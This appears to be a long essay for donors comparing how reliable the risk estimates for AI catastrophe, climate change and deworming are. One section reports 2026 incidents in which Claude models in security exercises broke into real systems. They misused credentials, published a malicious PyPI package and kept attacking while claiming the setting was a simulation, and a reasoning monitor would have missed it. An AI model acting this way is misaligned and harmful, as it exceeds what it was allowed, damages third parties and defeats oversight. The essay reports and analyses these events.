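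Splitting a question into steps can also make doom look likely. Harms imagines giving humanity a 99% chance of surviving AI in each of the next hundred years. Each estimate sounds cautious, but together they leave a 63% chance that AI kills everyone, because 0.99<sup>100</sup> is about 0.37. The blogger TFD sees a similar mistake in arguments that there are many separate ways for something to happen. Ten independent routes to catastrophe with a 10% chance each give a total of 65%, but if each should have had 1%, the total is just under 10%.

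Multiplying the probabilities of the premises correctly gives the chance that all of them are true, if each probability assumes the earlier premises are true. People who judge a long argument as a whole often forget this. Bentham's Bulldog points out that five steps with a 90% chance each make the conclusion only 59% likely. If Yudkowsky's conclusion needed all five steps of his argument, he would have to be about 99.9% sure of each step to be 99.5% sure of it.

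Jeff Kaufman had estimated the chance that cryonics works, meaning that doctors could one day revive people who had themselves frozen. Yudkowsky used this estimate as an especially bad example of the fallacy. Kaufman replied, in a response printed with *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, that his probabilities already assumed success at the earlier stages. Commenters complained that naming the fallacy lets people dismiss an estimate without finding a mistake in it. One recalled that the best forecasters in a large forecasting project had used the method all the time.

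The disagreement is therefore about the input probabilities, which a donor can test by dividing the argument differently. Carlsmith did this in an appendix, restating his case with fewer premises and in terms of things going well, while trying to keep his numbers consistent. He accepts most of Yudkowsky's warnings, but adds that using very few premises can hide how many things have to go wrong. He also notes that power-seeking AI could cause a catastrophe even if some of his premises are false, so the product of his probabilities is a lower bound on that danger.

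### Warnings from other scientists

Many leading AI researchers signed an open letter in March 2023 calling for a six-month pause in training systems more powerful than GPT-4. In *Big Bang, Low Bar*, the philosopher Huw Price uses warnings like theirs, and those of the Berkeley computer scientist Stuart Russell, to criticise the journal *Nature* for an editorial telling people to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday" and attend to the harm AI does today.

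Price accepts that there are major figures on both sides, and he doesn't claim that the worried scientists are right. He argues that ignoring a real danger would be much worse than responding to a false alarm. Emergency rooms treat many people for suspected heart attacks that turn out to be nothing for the same reason. He thinks anyone who wants to set aside a warning about human extinction should likewise have to show that the danger is extremely improbable.

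He suggests commercial flying as a crude standard. With about 100,000 flights a day and three serious accidents a year, the risk is roughly 1 in 10 million per flight, and he would treat that as an upper limit on an acceptable risk to the species. Even a 0.01% risk, the upper end of what Yann LeCun allows, is a thousand times higher. Exceeding the limit is a good reason to investigate a danger, but not a basis for deciding how much a donor should spend on it. Climate change, nuclear war and engineered diseases would all exceed the limit too, on most published estimates.

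The scientists' warnings don't depend on Yudkowsky's number, and people who build AI are better placed than most to notice technical mistakes in the argument. But Price says they mainly worry that an AI may pursue its goals in ways its makers didn't intend, which is also what worries Yudkowsky and Carlsmith. A donor can therefore count the signatories as many people who have checked one argument, but not as the source of many separate arguments.

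Equally distinguished people have looked at the same argument and rejected it. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) used language models to extract the reasoning of guests on Lex Fridman's podcast, and found 106 pessimistic conclusions about existential risk, 87 optimistic and 16 neutral. A podcast host's guests aren't a fair sample of experts, so the totals mean little, but the reasons are informative. The two sides mostly differed over forecasts and over what causes what. LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, agree about what AI can do now and that extinction would be unacceptable, but disagree about how fast AI will improve and whether people could recover from its failures.

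Experience could in principle settle disagreements of that kind, and by 2026 there was some to go on.

### What AI systems have done

In September 2026, Anthropic published an assessment of four incidents in which its Claude models broke into other organisations' computer systems. All four happened during security exercises in which the model had to find secret information on a target machine. The model was told it had no internet access, but a configuration mistake had left it connected.

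In the worst case, a model called Claude Mythos 5 tried to use other people's credentials for payment services, and looked for cryptocurrency to pay for a phone number it needed to register an email address. When this failed, it found a free email provider and opened an account with PyPI, the public library from which most Python software is installed. It published a malicious package there. Fifteen systems installed the package, and the model used credentials from one of them to get into a security company's database.

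Mythos 5 repeatedly wrote in its reasoning that it was in a simulation. Anthropic at first took these statements at face value and described the incidents as closer to operational failures. It then showed the same evidence, one piece at a time, to fresh copies of the model, which were much more likely to recognise a real system. It also re-ran parts of the exercise with clearer signs that the targets were real. The model more readily acknowledged that it might do harm, but it kept attacking until the evidence was unambiguous. Anthropic now describes the model's behaviour as biased reasoning and recklessness.

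The other models behaved differently. Claude Opus 4.7 identified its target as a real company but assumed it had permission because the company had the same name as the fictional target. An internal research model stopped as soon as it recognised that its surroundings were real, but carried on in most re-runs. Not every incident in 2026 started with a configuration mistake. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, in which testers deliberately gave Mythos 5 internet access and it then took unauthorised actions.

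These events are good evidence for some of Carlsmith's premises. Companies are clearly willing to build systems that plan and act for many hours. Anthropic had also released models whose recklessness its own checks had missed, which somewhat supports the idea that unsafe systems can look good enough to use. Mythos 5 went looking for money and accounts because they would help with its task, as the theory of instrumental convergence predicts.

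The incidents are much weaker evidence about extinction. Each involved a single copy of a model trying to finish the exercise it had been given. Anthropic found no sign that copies worked together, pursued goals beyond the task or tried to hide what had happened, and a search of some 481 million records found no other case as serious. The damage was far below a trillion dollars. Trying too hard to win an exercise is also quite different from trying to keep power permanently, though Yudkowsky would say that an AI only needs a larger task and more ability to go from the first to the second.

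How far a donor should raise her estimate depends on how surprising the incidents would be if AI weren't going to cause a catastrophe. If she started at 5% and thinks the incidents were twice as likely if AI is going to cause a catastrophe as if it isn't, she should move to about 9.5%. If they were only a tenth more likely, she should move to about 5.5%. People who expect AI to fail in small, correctable ways also expected incidents like these, so the smaller increase seems more accurate.

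The evidence about detection may deserve more weight, because the hopeful view depends on people noticing failures in time. Anthropic tested a new system for monitoring its models' reasoning and found that it would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the monitor also accepted the model's claims about a simulation. Some of Anthropic's other safeguards would have blocked the attack. In a reconstruction of the exercise, Mythos 5 did something severely harmful about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time. The lower rate may not show progress, because the newer models acted only after stating, correctly this time, that the exercise was simulated.

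None of this evidence depends on Yudkowsky's judgement, but it comes from a company assessing its own products. The company has given METR access to the records and to its staff for an independent investigation.

People who disagree can fit the same behaviour into their views. Bentham's Bulldog had described existing models as "nice and friendly". Harms replied that they mostly look friendly because they are too weak to do real harm when they go wrong. The 2026 incidents count against Bentham's Bulldog's description, but they can't show what a much stronger system would do.

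### Is one per cent enough?

*Precise P(doom) isn't very important for prioritization or strategy* proposes avoiding most of this argument by checking only whether the risk from AI is above 1%. This works only for readers who agree with the post that every other existential risk is below 1%. Toby Ord's figures imply about a 3% chance of catastrophe from engineered diseases, so an AI risk of 1% would rank second. On the superforecasters' figures, an AI risk of 0.38% is enough to rank above both nuclear war and engineered diseases. The threshold is therefore the size of the next-largest risk. Commenters also asked whether the 1% covered the next ten years or the next eighty, and the post's author conceded that the order of magnitude matters.

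The donor also has to believe that the risk is at least 1%. Richard Yetter-Chappell (2025) argues in *Rule High Stakes In, Not Out* that even a small chance is enough when a great deal is at stake. Suppose she is 99% confident in a theory on which a grant for AI safety would save 10 lives, and gives a 1% chance to another on which it would save 10 million. On average the grant saves about 100,000 lives, nearly all of them because of the theory she thinks is probably false. A critic can't lower that average much by showing that the first theory is likely to be true, and would have to show that the second is almost impossible or that the grant might do equally enormous harm.

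If the donor should have said one in a million instead of 1%, the average falls to about 20 lives.

David Thorstad, who wants people to argue for such figures, gives another reason to doubt the 1% in *Epistemics (Part 10)*. At most a hundred incompatible claims about the far future can each have a 1% probability, and it is easy to invent thousands, so most must have far less. He adds that relying on several small probabilities makes the combined probability much smaller. An argument might require an enormous future population, a lasting fall in risk, and the truth of a moral theory on which tiny chances of huge rewards should decide everything. If each has a 1% chance and they are independent, the chance of all three is one in a million.

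He treats the time of perils in the same way. He says existential risk work has astronomical value only if the danger is very high now, falls by a factor of 10,000 or 100,000 within a few centuries, and then stays low for a million years or more. He doubts that these claims together deserve a probability of 1%. But Yudkowsky's warning about lists of stages applies here too. Whatever made the risk fall so far, such as a superintelligence that protects people, might well keep it low, so the last claim is much more likely if the others are true.

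The risk needn't fall suddenly either. A commenter called tobycrisford argued under Yetter-Chappell's essay that anyone who takes the time of perils seriously must think extinction absurdly unlikely in some later century. He withdrew this when he saw that the risk could fall gradually, with this century's risk divided by two in the second century, by three in the third, and so on. Suppose it is 20% this century, 10% in the next, 6.7% in the third and 2% in the tenth. If every century is worth the same and humanity can last at most a billion years, the future is worth about 430,000 centuries, compared with four at a constant 20%. Cutting this century's risk by a tenth then gains about 10,700 centuries of human life, compared with a tenth of a century in Thorstad's simple model.

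But the large figure requires the world to actually become safer. The commenter thought that surviving for a long time would be evidence that the risk had been low all along. If so, people have only learned that they live in one of the safer possible worlds. The risk is constant in each of those worlds, so Thorstad's result holds in each, and the same work gains only a tenth of a century.

A donor who cares only about people alive today can ignore this dispute, since a 1% chance of killing eight billion people amounts to 80 million expected deaths. She still has to meet Thorstad's demand for evidence, because he also doubts that AI poses a substantial near-term risk that anyone can reduce. Yetter-Chappell answers, in a comment on *Epistemics (Part 10)*, that neither side may treat its own starting point as the default and leave all the arguing to the other. That is fair, but a donor who finds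 1% plausible then needs an argument to offer someone who doesn't. She can cite Carlsmith's premises and the record of AI misbehaviour, which together make a risk of a few per cent reasonable to believe, although a careful reader could still put it well below 1%.

### Which decisions change

Only some decisions depend on whether p(doom) is 1%, 10% or 95%. Suppose a large research programme would double the odds of survival. Suppose also that a worldwide halt to the most advanced AI would remove nine-tenths of the danger, but would do as much harm as a five-percentage-point rise in the risk of catastrophe, through lost medical progress, enforcement and possible wars. All these figures are invented. The table gives the benefits in percentage points.

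| p(doom) | Benefit of the research | Benefit of the halt | Halt, after its cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.5 | 0.9 | −4.1 |
| 10% | 4.7 | 9 | +4 |
| 95% | 4.5 | 85.5 | +80.5 |

The research is worth funding in every row if it costs less than the equivalent of half a percentage point, so the donor can support it without relying on Yudkowsky's estimate. The halt is a good idea only if p(doom) is above about 5.6%, so she would reject it at 1% and support it at 10%. If the halt's downside were equivalent to 20 points instead of five, the threshold would rise to about 22%, and Carlsmith's estimate would no longer be high enough to justify it.

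A commenter on *Precise P(doom)* who works on prioritisation gave further examples. Governments and companies may want to race so that a dangerous rival doesn't build AGI first. Whether they should depends on how the harm from the rival's AGI compares with the chance that their own haste causes an accident. The same comparison affects how long a company should delay a new model for safety testing. The post's author replied that a 1% chance of extinction ought to make everyone very cautious anyway. It probably should, but a company that accepts this still has to decide whether to wait a month or ten years.

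Bentham's Bulldog called his own 2.6% estimate "totally fucking insane" as a risk for humanity to run, and urged readers to take jobs in AI alignment, the work of making AI pursue the goals people intend. He worried that people who are nearly certain of doom come to think only a ban is worth pursuing. Harms, who does alignment research at MIRI, answered that MIRI wants a ban largely to give such research time to catch up. Both think the research matters, but they disagree about whether it can succeed at the speed AI is now improving.

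Harms also noticed that Bentham's Bulldog had included the possibility of a worldwide ban in his 10% chance that nobody ever builds superintelligence, so the 2.6% can't show that a ban is unnecessary.

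## Does the same objection apply to climate change?

A donor might work on climate change because warming could end civilisation, or because it will do great harm even if civilisation survives. The first reason depends on a probability of catastrophe, just as the case for working on AI risk does. In Ord's table that probability is 1 in 1,000, a hundredth of his figure for AI.

The argument about lesser harms doesn't depend on a single estimate. In *Climate change and longtermism*, John Halstead (2022) expects worse floods in Asia, droughts in countries whose farmers rely on rain, and more dangerous heat in the tropics. Burning fossil fuels also kills millions of people through air pollution. The evidence for these harms comes from many separate fields, and air pollution would still kill people even if researchers were wrong about droughts. A single estimate matters only when someone adds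 up the harms in money and relies on one study's total.

### Where the low extinction figures come from

Ord's estimate of 1 in 1,000 is a judgement. In *The Precipice*, he looked for ways that warming could destroy humanity's future, found none that seemed likely to, and left some probability for effects that scientists may have missed.

Halstead, who did his research for the philosopher William MacAskill's book *What We Owe the Future*, tried to calculate the risk by estimating how much carbon people would burn, how much that would warm the planet and how much harm the warming would do. Under 2022 policies, he thought warming would most likely reach about 2.7°C above pre-industrial temperatures, with about a 5% chance of 4°C. The chance of 6°C had once looked higher than 10%, but he now put it well below 1%. Clean technology and climate policy had improved, and scientists had learned more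 about how strongly temperature responds to carbon dioxide.

Halstead thought the most plausible way for warming to kill everyone directly was a runaway greenhouse effect, in which warming causes more warming until the planet is uninhabitable. Models suggest that this would take at least 3,000 parts per million of carbon dioxide in the air, compared with 415 when he wrote. His highest estimate for recoverable fossil fuels is 3 trillion tonnes of carbon. Burning all of it would add about 1,400 parts per million, bringing the total to about 1,800, even if the oceans and forests absorbed nothing. The Earth has also been more than 17°C hotter several times without a runaway effect. He built several models of direct extinction and struggled to get the risk above 1 in 100,000 over all time.

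This figure has much better support than any p(doom) because a reader can check the amount of fuel, the threshold and the geological record separately. But the case for ruling out extreme heat also depends on a forecast of what people will do. Some models suggest that above 1,200 parts per million, changes in the clouds would add 8°C to the 5°C people had already caused. There may be enough fuel to reach that level. Halstead thinks hundreds of millions of people could die in such a world, but he struggles to think of a plausible way to get there. Burning all the recoverable fuel would require much better coal-mining technology and a dramatic slowdown in clean energy. He is probably right, but his conclusion relies on predictions about energy and politics, not on physics alone.

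Halstead also modelled the indirect risk that warming helps to start a war between great powers. In the scenario he finds most plausible, warming damages farming, failed harvests lead to civil conflict, and the conflict draws in other countries. His best guess for existential catastrophe by indirect routes was again about 1 in 100,000, and he struggled to get it above 1 in 1,000. He admits that there is "essentially no literature" on many of the inputs, and warns that a model like this can look more precise than it is. This estimate deserves far less trust than the earlier one. It is a subjective probability with the reasoning laid out, much like Carlsmith's estimate for AI.

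80,000 Hours, which advises people on choosing careers that do good, also separates direct from indirect extinction risk in its *Climate change problem profile*. A commenter said that essentially no serious researcher thinks climate change has a significant chance of causing extinction directly, so the debate should be about the indirect risk. The commenter asked for the reasoning behind the claim that reducing an upstream cause such as warming matters less than working on the dangers it might worsen. They also asked for the reasoning behind 80,000 Hours' claim about how much climate change adds to those dangers, which it introduces with "our guess is".

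These low estimates aren't independent. Ord, MacAskill and 80,000 Hours belong to the same small movement, and Halstead was working for MacAskill. A donor who drops climate change because they all give low figures may be counting one opinion several times. She should also allow for mistakes. Suppose she gives Halstead's models a 1% chance of being unsound, and would put the risk at 1 in 1,000 if they were. The formula from *Probing the Improbable* then raises his estimate from 1 in 100,000 to about 1 in 50,000. The result is still tiny because the 1 in 1,000 estimate was also low.

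### Too high or too low?

Thorstad thinks Ord's 1 in 1,000 estimate for climate change is much too high. He used it as his first example of an exaggerated risk because more evidence is available about climate change than about AI or engineered diseases. Halstead's estimate for direct extinction supports him, though Ord's figure also covers a collapse from which humanity never recovers.

The science writer Adam Becker thinks Ord and MacAskill are too relaxed about climate change. In passages that Manuel Del Río Rodríguez (2025) quotes in *More Everything Forever—a new book critique of EA*, Becker calls them "out of step with the scientific mainstream opinion" on what extreme warming would do to civilisation. He accuses them of failing to imagine how warming could interact with other dangers, and of ignoring experts they had consulted.

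Del Río Rodríguez checked the sources in Becker's notes. The note for the claim about mainstream opinion led to a philosopher's review of MacAskill's book. Another led to an article by Émile Torres, a critic of longtermism, who had contacted "a number of leading researchers". These sources are poor evidence of what most climate scientists believe. But Becker's point about interactions doesn't depend on them and deserves an answer.

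Luke Kemp, one of the experts Becker relies on, and his colleagues had made a similar argument in *Climate Endgame* (2022). They said scientists had done too little work on warming of 3°C or more, and on how famine, extreme weather, war and disease might worsen one another. The paper called for more research and gave no probability of its own. The lack of research makes it hard to be confident in a figure like 1 in 100,000, though it doesn't make collapse likely.

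Research on extreme warming also has problems. A commenter on Del Río Rodríguez's post cited a 2023 estimate by Richards and colleagues that about 6 billion people would starve by 2100 if the world warmed by 8–12°C or more. The commenter thought this far too high because the calculation held the area of farmland constant, which left out any crops people would plant in new places when the old fields failed. Warming of that size by 2100 is also extremely unlikely.

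Most economic models of climate change leave out war and mass migration, so they can't estimate the chance that either will bring down civilisation. One reply is that wars need a cause, and it is hard to see what that would be if warming only slightly reduces the amount of food. Halstead argues similarly that dangers with larger direct effects usually have larger indirect ones, and he thinks this applies even more to biotechnology. The rule is sensible, but it could fail where a small direct effect is enough to cause a disaster, such as a war between two nuclear powers already close to fighting. Halstead considers India and Pakistan and concludes that other causes of conflict matter much more than climate change.

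The evidence has also changed in both directions since Ord wrote his book. Ord judged in 2024 that the risk had been falling, partly because people now expect less warming. A commenter replied that the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that reviews climate science, now expects many harms at lower temperatures than it did in 2014. Some global harms appeared to start about a degree lower, which could offset much of the improvement in warming forecasts, though the commenter advised some scepticism about the IPCC chart showing this.

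How much this matters for the ranking depends on the estimate for AI. Ord's figures put the risk from AI far above the risk from climate change. But if a donor combines his 0.1% for climate change with the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI, the two risks are within a factor of four, even before allowing for the different definitions of catastrophe that Ord and the superforecasters use.

Another commenter on Becker's book suggested a different reason climate change might matter as much as AI. Even if people recovered from a collapse, they might have less fuel and a second dangerous period to survive. If a collapse lowers the chance of a good long-term future by a tenth, it is a tenth as bad as extinction. Extreme climate change would then matter as much as AI if it were ten times as likely as AI killing everyone. The commenter considered that ratio at least defensible, but Halstead's odds make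 it hard to defend for anyone with a p(doom) of several per cent, unless warming of 2 or 3°C can also cause a collapse.

Halstead's own ranking relies heavily on neglectedness. He says that philanthropists spend about $10 billion a year on climate change and that society overall spends about $1 trillion. An extra $10 million therefore adds 0.1% to the philanthropic total and 0.001% to the overall one. He wants other catastrophic risks to receive similar attention, without taking any away from climate change. This part of his argument would still hold if his extinction estimate were ten times too low.

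### The survey that nobody has done

In the same online discussion, a commenter who had talked to people at the IPCC complained of a double standard. Effective altruists often assume that climate experts worry much less about existential risk from warming than AI experts do about existential risk from AI. The commenter pointed out that AI researchers have answered surveys about their p(doom), but nobody seems to have asked climate scientists for theirs.

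When someone asked what the IPCC people had actually said, the commenter replied that they thought the world economy would probably shrink against people's wishes in the medium term unless countries soon made deep cuts in emissions. Another participant wondered whether this was the IPCC's official view. That participant had thought the IPCC expected a richer world in 2100, but found nothing to confirm this in 15 minutes of searching.

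The complaint about the comparison is fair, even though a shrinking economy isn't an existential catastrophe and a few private conversations can't show what climate scientists in general believe. A fundraiser who says that experts put the risk at 5% for AI and 0.1% for climate change is comparing the median answer from a survey of AI researchers with one philosopher's judgement. Ord avoids this mismatch in his table by estimating both risks himself, but both figures then depend on one person's judgement.

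One commenter guessed that the median climate expert would put the chance of human extinction from climate change well below Ord's 0.1%. A survey might not settle the matter, because answers can depend heavily on how the question is asked. When the Forecasting Research Institute changed how it asked the public about AI, the median answer fell by a factor of 600,000. If a survey asked climate scientists for percentages, many would probably give answers like 1% and 5% too, and the gap between the climate and AI estimates could shrink without anyone learning more about the climate.

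Becker uses the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's criticisms of the AI surveys, including their vague definitions, unrepresentative samples and speculative answers. Anyone who accepts those criticisms has little reason to want the same survey of climate scientists, but also should not use the AI surveys as evidence that AI is the greater danger.

The University of Exeter and Carbon Tracker, a financial think tank, surveyed climate scientists for a report published in February 2026. In Carbon Tracker's *Media Resources*, the report's lead author, Jesse Abrams, says the scientists were "unambiguous" that economic models underestimate the damage from climate change, because the models leave out cascading failures, thresholds and shocks that make one another worse. This is useful evidence about the direction of the models' error, but it doesn't give a probability that civilisation will end.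 A scientist who understands ice sheets may also know little about how governments behave in a famine.

### Turning degrees into dollars

To express the harm from warming in money, economists use a *damage function*, a formula that converts changes in the climate into lost income. The simplest version is

loss as a share of GDP = *a* × (warming)<sup>2</sup>

where GDP is the value of everything an economy produces in a year and *a* is a constant. *A quantitative approach to evaluating the GWP timescale through implicit discount rates* uses this formula with a constant from DICE, a well-known model by the economist William Nordhaus, and also tries exponents of 1.5 and 3.

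Suppose 3°C of warming costs 2% of GDP. Then *a* is about 0.22%, and 6°C costs 8%. With an exponent of 3, the loss at 6°C would be 16%, and with 1.5 it would be 5.7%. All three formulas give a 2% loss at 3°C, so we can't use evidence about moderate warming to choose between them for extreme warming.

Economists estimate the damage in two main ways. *Bottom-up* models add up the effects on areas such as farming, health, flooding and energy. *Top-down* models project forward from how economies have performed in hotter and cooler years. Halstead reports losses of around 5% at 4°C from bottom-up models and about 25% from some top-down ones. He trusts the bottom-up models more, though he says even the best of them leave out some important costs.

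Much of the difference among top-down studies comes from their assumptions about how long the harm lasts. Suppose an economy would grow by 2% a year without climate change. If a hot year cuts its income by half a per cent and it then fully recovers, the loss stays at half a per cent. If warming instead lowers its growth rate to 1.5% for 75 years, it ends up 31% poorer than it would have been.

The results vary accordingly. Altiorem's *Recalibrating climate risk*, a summary of the Exeter and Carbon Tracker report, mentions models that estimate losses of only 2% at 3°C of warming. *Climate damage projections beyond annual temperature* (2024) estimates 10%, with a range of 5.1% to 14.9%. In 2024 the Network for Greening the Financial System (NGFS), a group of central banks and financial supervisors, adopted a damage function that gives a loss of about 30%, according to Carbon Tracker's *NGFS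 scenarios and the damage done*.

| Estimate | Warming | Loss of GDP |
|---|---|---|
| Some older models | 3°C | 2% |
| Recent bottom-up models | 4°C | about 5% |
| *Climate damage projections* | 3°C | 10% |
| Some top-down models | 4°C | about 25% |
| NGFS scenarios from 2024 | 3°C | about 30% |

All of these losses are relative to a world without climate change, or without any more of it. An economy that grows by 2% a year for 75 years becomes about 4.4 times as large, and a 30% loss would still leave it about three times as large as today. The NGFS expects growth in all its scenarios. Carbon Tracker objects that this assumes much of what is in dispute, since severe warming might stop growth. A damage function that subtracts a percentage from a growing economy can't be used to test that possibility.

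### Nineteen per cent, and what happened to it

The 30% came from a study that its authors have since retracted. In April 2024, Maximilian Kotz, Anders Levermann and Leonie Wenz of the Potsdam Institute for Climate Impact Research (PIK) published *The economic commitment of climate change* in *Nature*. They estimated that by mid-century, incomes would be 19% lower than without further climate change, a loss of $38 trillion a year. With high emissions, incomes would be about 62% lower by 2100.

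They had compared local weather with economic growth in regions within countries, whereas most earlier work used national figures. They also included rainfall and day-to-day swings in temperature, and allowed for the effects of a bad year lasting up to ten years.

The NGFS put their damage function into its scenarios that November, which banks and supervisors use to examine how climate change could affect the financial system. In NGFS (2024), the estimated loss in 2050 rose from between 2% and 5%, depending on the scenario, to between 7% and 15%. The update also included new economic data and policies, but the damage function was the main reason for the higher losses, mostly because it let the effects of a bad year persist. The objection about relying on one model was correct for these estimates.

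Tom Bearpark, Dylan Hogan and Solomon Hsiang found the problem by removing one country at a time from the data and repeating the analysis. A donor might apply the same kind of sensitivity test to p(doom). When they removed Uzbekistan, the loss by 2050 fell from 19% to 6%, and the loss by 2100 from 62% to 23%. Removing any other country barely changed the result, according to the Daily Herald's *This climate study made a big error*.

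The data showed Uzbekistan's economy shrinking by almost 90% in 2000 and some of its regions growing by more than 90% in 2010. World Bank figures for the country over 40 years range from a 0.2% fall to 7.7% growth. PIK's *Questions and answers about Nature study on economic damages* (2025) traces the error to the figures for 1995–1999, which were converted at market exchange rates instead of rates that adjust for local prices. The figures from 2000 onwards came from a different source, so the economy appeared to collapse that year.

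Christof Schötz, a researcher at PIK and the Technical University of Munich, found a different fault, which was that Kotz and his co-authors hadn't properly allowed for neighbouring regions often doing well or badly together. A hundred such regions provide less evidence than a hundred unrelated economies would, so the results looked more certain than they were. Retraction Watch (2025) quotes Schötz's view that, after a proper correction, they would be "statistically insignificant", meaning that the data couldn't rule out zero effect.

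The revised analysis corrects the Uzbek data, changes the controls for long-term economic trends and allows for links between regions up to 500 kilometres apart. The estimated mid-century loss fell only from 18.8% to 17.4%, but the likely range widened from 11–29% to 6–31%. PIK's *Nature study on economic damages from climate change revised* (2025) puts the new loss at $32 trillion a year. The dollar figure fell by more than the percentage because the revised analysis puts more of the damage in poorer regions, which have less income to lose. A donor who cares most about the poor should therefore be careful with dollar totals.

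Removing Uzbekistan gives 6% and correcting its data gives 17%, mainly because the revised paper also uses a different method. Hsiang objected to changing an experiment's design "to get the answer you want". PIK replies that the revised method is less sensitive to Uzbekistan, and that leaving the country out now gives a result within the main range. Schötz told Retraction Watch that the revision still doesn't account for strong links between distant regions in the same economic zone. A donor without the training to judge these points should treat both 6% and 17% as possible.

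Nature decided that the changes went beyond a correction, and the authors retracted the study on 3 December 2025. They planned to submit a new version for peer review, according to PIK's *Authors retract Nature study on economic damages from climate change* (2025). The same day, NGFS (2025) told users to take the retraction into account and promised a new method for the scenarios due at the end of 2026. The NGFS's short-term scenarios had never used the study.

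The general case for cutting emissions predates this study and doesn't depend on its 19% figure. The EDHEC Climate Institute's *Climate economics isn't broken* similarly argues that a dispute about the size of the damage doesn't remove the threat. But the error still mattered for decisions based on the size of the damage. A bank that planned for a 15% loss, or a donor who ranked climate work above malaria nets because of the $38 trillion figure, had relied on an estimate that changed by a factor of three when one country was removed from the data.

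The 19% was also the wrong number for estimating how much good emission cuts would do. The word "commitment" in the study's title refers to mid-century losses that the world could hardly avoid, whatever it did about emissions. Cuts made now mostly prevent damage after that. PIK stresses that the mid-century losses are about five times the cost of limiting warming to 2°C, down from six times in the original study. This comparison makes the damage look large, but a donor needs to know how much of it her money would prevent.

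### Weitzman and the hottest possibilities

The economist Martin Weitzman argued that the most likely amount of warming might be the wrong thing to look at. If very high temperatures would do enough harm, they can account for most of the expected loss even though they probably won't happen.

In *GHG Targets as Insurance Against Catastrophic Climate Damages* (2012), he added a term to a standard damage function so that losses rise steeply at high temperatures. The standard function gives a loss of 2.1% at 3°C and 7.9% at 6°C, while his gives 2.9% and 50%. If the world will warm by either 3°C or 6°C, the expected losses are as follows.

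| Chance of 6°C | Standard function | Weitzman's function |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 2.7% | 7.6% |
| 1% | 2.2% | 3.4% |

Under Weitzman's function, the hotter outcome, 6°C, accounts for two-thirds of the expected loss if its probability is 10%, and about 15% if its probability is 1%. Counting welfare instead of money would increase these shares, because losing half of one's income usually hurts more than fifty times as much as losing 1%.

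Weitzman had reached a more extreme conclusion in *On Modeling and Interpreting the Economics of Catastrophic Climate Change* (2009). If each extra degree of warming is half as likely as the one before but does three times as much harm, each degree adds one and a half times as much to the expected loss as the previous one, and the total grows without limit. He showed that something like this can happen when people have too little evidence to rule out extreme temperatures.

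One objection to Weitzman's argument is that humanity can't lose more than everything it has. Capping the loss makes the expected loss finite, but the result may then depend mostly on where the cap is set, which nobody can measure. The argument therefore relies on the probability of extreme heat and the harm it would do, rather than on a single best estimate of warming. Weitzman's figure of a 50% loss at 6°C was an assumption.

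Halstead's figures weaken the argument a good deal, since he thinks the chance of 6°C of warming has fallen from over 10% to well below 1%. But the University of Exeter's *Actuaries call for policymakers to consider risk of climate ‘ruin’* describes a report in which actuaries, who calculate risks for insurers and pension funds, recommend planning for the worst case. They cite new research suggesting that doubling greenhouse gases could warm the world by 7°C or more.

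Someone who uses Weitzman's argument to prioritise climate change has to accept its use for AI too. People often give AI catastrophe a much higher probability than Halstead gives 6°C of warming, though with far less evidence. Equally, a critic who dismisses a 1% chance of AI catastrophe as too speculative to count can't rely on a 1% chance of extreme warming without explaining why that estimate deserves more trust.

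### Where the climate estimates are stronger

Scientists have a good explanation for warming. Physicists can measure how carbon dioxide absorbs heat, and thermometers have already recorded more than a degree of warming. Research groups build climate models and compare them with past temperatures and with each other's results. As Narayanan and Kapoor complained, forecasts of AI catastrophe are based on neither a theory like this nor past cases.

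Climate researchers also usually publish a range. *Advancing the estimation of future climate impacts within the United States* estimates that climate change will cost the country $2.9 trillion a year by 2090, with a 95% range from $510 billion to $12 trillion. That range shows readers how uncertain the average is, whereas Yudkowsky's 99.5% comes without a comparable range.

But a published range covers only the uncertainties that the researchers included in their model. When Bearpark and his colleagues left out Uzbekistan, they got 6%, which is below the Kotz study's original range of 11–29%. Peer review hadn't caught the problem. An anonymous reviewer wrote of having "a hard time in believing the results", but approved the study after some discussion with the authors.

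The error took about 16 months to become public, and critics could find it because they could rerun the analysis without one country. *Global inequalities in weather forecasts* (2026) uses a dataset of regional incomes but replaces the regional figures for Uzbekistan with national ones because of the critique. Although a mistake in shared data can affect several studies, researchers can correct it in all of them once it is known. Critics can't check Yudkowsky's estimate for an equally large mistake by removing data and rerunning the analysis.

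The evidence is much weaker on whether warming could make societies collapse. Researchers have mostly studied civil wars, and Halstead reports that they agree climate has so far mattered much less than poverty and weak government. They disagree strongly about whether this will remain true, and they have hardly studied wars between states. Better temperature measurements won't show whether India and Pakistan would fight after several failed harvests. For someone mainly worried about such a war, Halstead recommends working directly on relations between the countries that might fight.

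## Does it apply to deworming, nuclear winter and animal welfare?

Leaving Uzbekistan out of the data cut one estimate of climate damage by about two-thirds. A donor can run a similar check on other causes by asking who produced the key estimate, whether anyone independent has reproduced it, and whether she would still fund the cause without it. Much of the case for deworming children comes from one experiment in Kenya. Warnings of nuclear winter come largely from one group of climate scientists. Comparisons between helping animals and helping people depend on a conversion rate that nobody can measure.

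### One experiment in Kenya

Roundworms alone infect around a billion people, and treating a child for worms costs about 50 cents. Programmes give the pills to every child in a school because they cost less than a test and seem to have only minor side effects. The pills clearly reduce infections, but GiveWell's *Combination Deworming*, published in 2013 and last updated in 2025, finds little evidence that they make children much healthier. Worms kill very few people, and reviews of trials suggest that treatment adds about 0.1 kg to a child's weight on average and has no effect on height or school performance.

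The main reason to donate is therefore that children who grow up without worms may earn more as adults. Almost all the evidence for this comes from an experiment that the economists Edward Miguel and Michael Kremer ran in 75 schools in Busia, in western Kenya, in the late 1990s. Some schools started treatment earlier than others. Absence from school fell by about a quarter, although test scores didn't improve. Researchers surveyed the pupils about 10, 15 and 20 years after treatment. Averaged over the three surveys, people from the schools that started earlier earned and spent about 11% more. That is a large effect for a few pills, but *Economic losers*, a review by another charity evaluator, SoGive, points out that it isn't statistically significant.

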